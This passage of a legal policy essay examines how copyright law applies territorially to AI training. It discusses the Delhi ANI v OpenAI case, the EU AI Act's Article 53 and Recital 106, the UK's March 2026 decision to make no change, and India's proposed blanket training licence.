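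The lawsuit by authors and newspapers against OpenAI would be a closer guide for ANI. Fair use was still in dispute in that case in November 2026, when the American music industry filed a brief because its own lawsuits against AI companies depend on the same question (Cooke, 2026, *Music industry intervenes in Open AI's big legal battle with newspapers*).

So under a strict territorial rule, Indian owners could still sue in America over training there. They would have to use an unfamiliar and expensive legal system, probably without statutory damages, and might lose on fair use. An owner can also lose in India because of a copyright exception, as ANI provisionally did in Delhi. The more lasting drawback of the rule is that American judges, rather than India's Parliament, would decide which uses of Indian journalism for training in America need a licence.

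### One dataset under many laws

If access from a country were enough for its copyright law to apply, developers could be subject to many countries' laws at once. Suppose an American company's crawler collects public web pages from servers around the world and saves them in Virginia. If every country followed the Delhi court's reasoning, saving the dataset would be subject to American law and the law of every country the pages came from.

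Those laws differ. The table draws mainly on the UK government's comparison of national exceptions and on the Delhi ruling.

| Source of the page | Main exception for commercial training | What the developer would have to check |
|---|---|---|
| India | Fair dealing, on the Delhi court's provisional view | Whether its use is private and fair |
| UK | None specific to commercial training | Whether it has a licence or can use a general exception |
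| Germany | Text and data mining | Whether the owner has opted out |
| Japan | Uses not meant for enjoying the work's expression | Whether the use unreasonably harms the owner, and whether the site restricts crawling |
| Singapore | Computational data analysis | Whether it had lawful access |

The developer would have to sort billions of pages by country before it knew which rule to follow. It could look up each server's location, but a British newspaper may use a server in Germany, and the same ANI story may appear on sites in Delhi and Tokyo. If it could not sort the pages reliably, it would have to follow the strictest law for all of them or risk infringement.

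A developer could also have to pay damages in more than one country for a single copy. An article taken from a server in Delhi and saved in Virginia could infringe both Indian and American copyright, and a successful fair use defence in America would not protect the developer in an Indian court. Judges could deduct what the owner had already received elsewhere, but conflicting orders would be harder to reconcile. One court might order the developer to delete a dataset that another had ordered it to preserve as evidence.

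This concern is serious but easy to overstate. Internet companies already deal with different privacy laws in different countries, and a judgment has little force where a developer has no assets or business. The burden would therefore fall mainly on large companies that can afford lawyers. India is one of OpenAI's biggest markets by number of users, according to the Reuters story in The Express Tribune, so the company could not easily ignore an Indian judgment.

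But a company that sells a service in India has chosen to do business there, whereas a crawler may reach an Indian server just by following a link. Justice Bansal's reasoning would be easier to defend if it applied only to developers that also offer their models in India, although the Copyright Act mentions no such condition for copying abroad.

### The EU's duty on companies that offer models

The EU's AI Act imposes a separate duty on companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere (Article 2). Article 53(1)(c) requires them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting owners' opt-outs from text and data mining.

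Under Recital 106, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, providers should comply with this duty wherever the copying for training takes place (European Commission, *Recital 106*). An earlier draft, quoted in JD Supra's *EU AI Act*, explains that no provider should gain an advantage in the EU by applying lower copyright standards. According to the law firm Freshfields, lawmakers apparently wanted to prevent a "race to the bottom". Justice Bansal had a similar concern, but the EU made its rule depend on the sale of the model.

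Lawyers disagree about the recital's legal effect. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that recitals are not legally binding and that Article 53 does not mention training outside the EU. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, contrasts copyright law, which depends on where an act occurs, with the AI Act, which regulates any model made available in the EU. He thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity, according to MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025).

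The words "comply with Union law" can be read in two ways. If EU copyright law does not cover copying in Virginia, a provider could argue that it complies with that law whatever it copies there, so its policy need not cover American training. On the wider reading, the provider must respect European opt-outs in Virginia too, because Article 53 specifically mentions them and a crawler can read an opt-out from anywhere.

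The wider reading makes better sense of the article, since the narrow one would leave the duty with little effect on models trained abroad. The EU Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot override the binding text, but judges can use one to choose between two possible meanings. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* notes that the recital's wording on foreign training covers only the copyright policy, not the separate duty to publish a summary of the training content. Such wording is hardly necessary for the summary, because a provider can describe its training data wherever it trained the model.

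Even on the wider reading, Article 53 does not make copying in Virginia an infringement of German copyright. The European Commission enforces the article's duty and can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A publisher could complain to the Commission, but a fine would not compensate the publisher.

Under the Act's original timetable, the duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission could fine providers from August 2026. According to *Infringing AI*, models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled on the recital.

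### The UK's decision to wait

The UK government asked in its consultation whether the law on models trained abroad needed clarifying. The Publishers' Association argued that a developer that trains a model abroad on protected works infringes UK copyright by offering it in Britain. Other copyright owners wanted a duty like the EU's. The IP Federation, which represents companies that own patents and other rights, opposed such changes and said the UK should attract developers with more favourable laws.

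In March 2026 the UK government proposed no change to copyright law for systems developed abroad "at this time". It feared that a change would lead some developers to withdraw their models from the UK, delay them or restrict their features, which would harm ordinary users and British startups that build on foreign models. The accompanying assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only illustrates the likely costs and benefits of the government's options.

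The risk that a developer will withdraw from a market depends on what the rule requires. A developer could follow machine-readable opt-outs and stay, but it might leave if it had to license every British work in an existing model or retrain the model. The government focused less on this difference than on the general danger of losing access to AI.

Justice Smith's interpretation of the law in the Getty case stands, subject to the appeal. The government says it will keep the issue under review and work with other countries and WIPO to bring their rules closer together.

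### India's proposed licence

In India, the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which is responsible for copyright policy, has proposed making developers pay. Under its working paper of 8 December 2025, described in LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, developers could train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully accessed. Owners could not refuse, but would receive royalties set under the statute. The European Commission's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) says the committee behind the paper rejected both a free exception for data mining, which technology companies wanted, and voluntary licensing, which creators preferred.

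Thyagarajan notes in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the working paper left open whether fair dealing already covers training, while Justice Bansal provisionally held that it covered OpenAI's training. The judge also thought developing a language model would be uneconomic if it required licences from many sources. A single blanket licence would avoid most of that difficulty, though developers would still have to pay for it.

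The territorial question would remain, because a developer needs a licence only for something the law would otherwise prohibit. If the Copyright Act does not cover training in America, OpenAI would not need an Indian licence for it. Indian developers would then pay royalties that their foreign competitors avoided, which would make training abroad more attractive.

Parliament could prevent this by basing the charge on sales in India, wherever the training took place. The proposal may offer a starting point, since royalties would fall due only when a developer commercialises its system, according to a notice on the Indian tax website TaxTMI. But that rule covers only the timing of payment, so a statute would need to expressly cover models trained abroad.

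The proposal has made little visible progress. Public consultation on the first paper ended on 6 February 2026, and the committee had promised a second paper that month. *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported on 4 October that the committee had still not prepared it. The Delhi appeal judges may therefore have to rule on training abroad before Parliament considers a bill on it.
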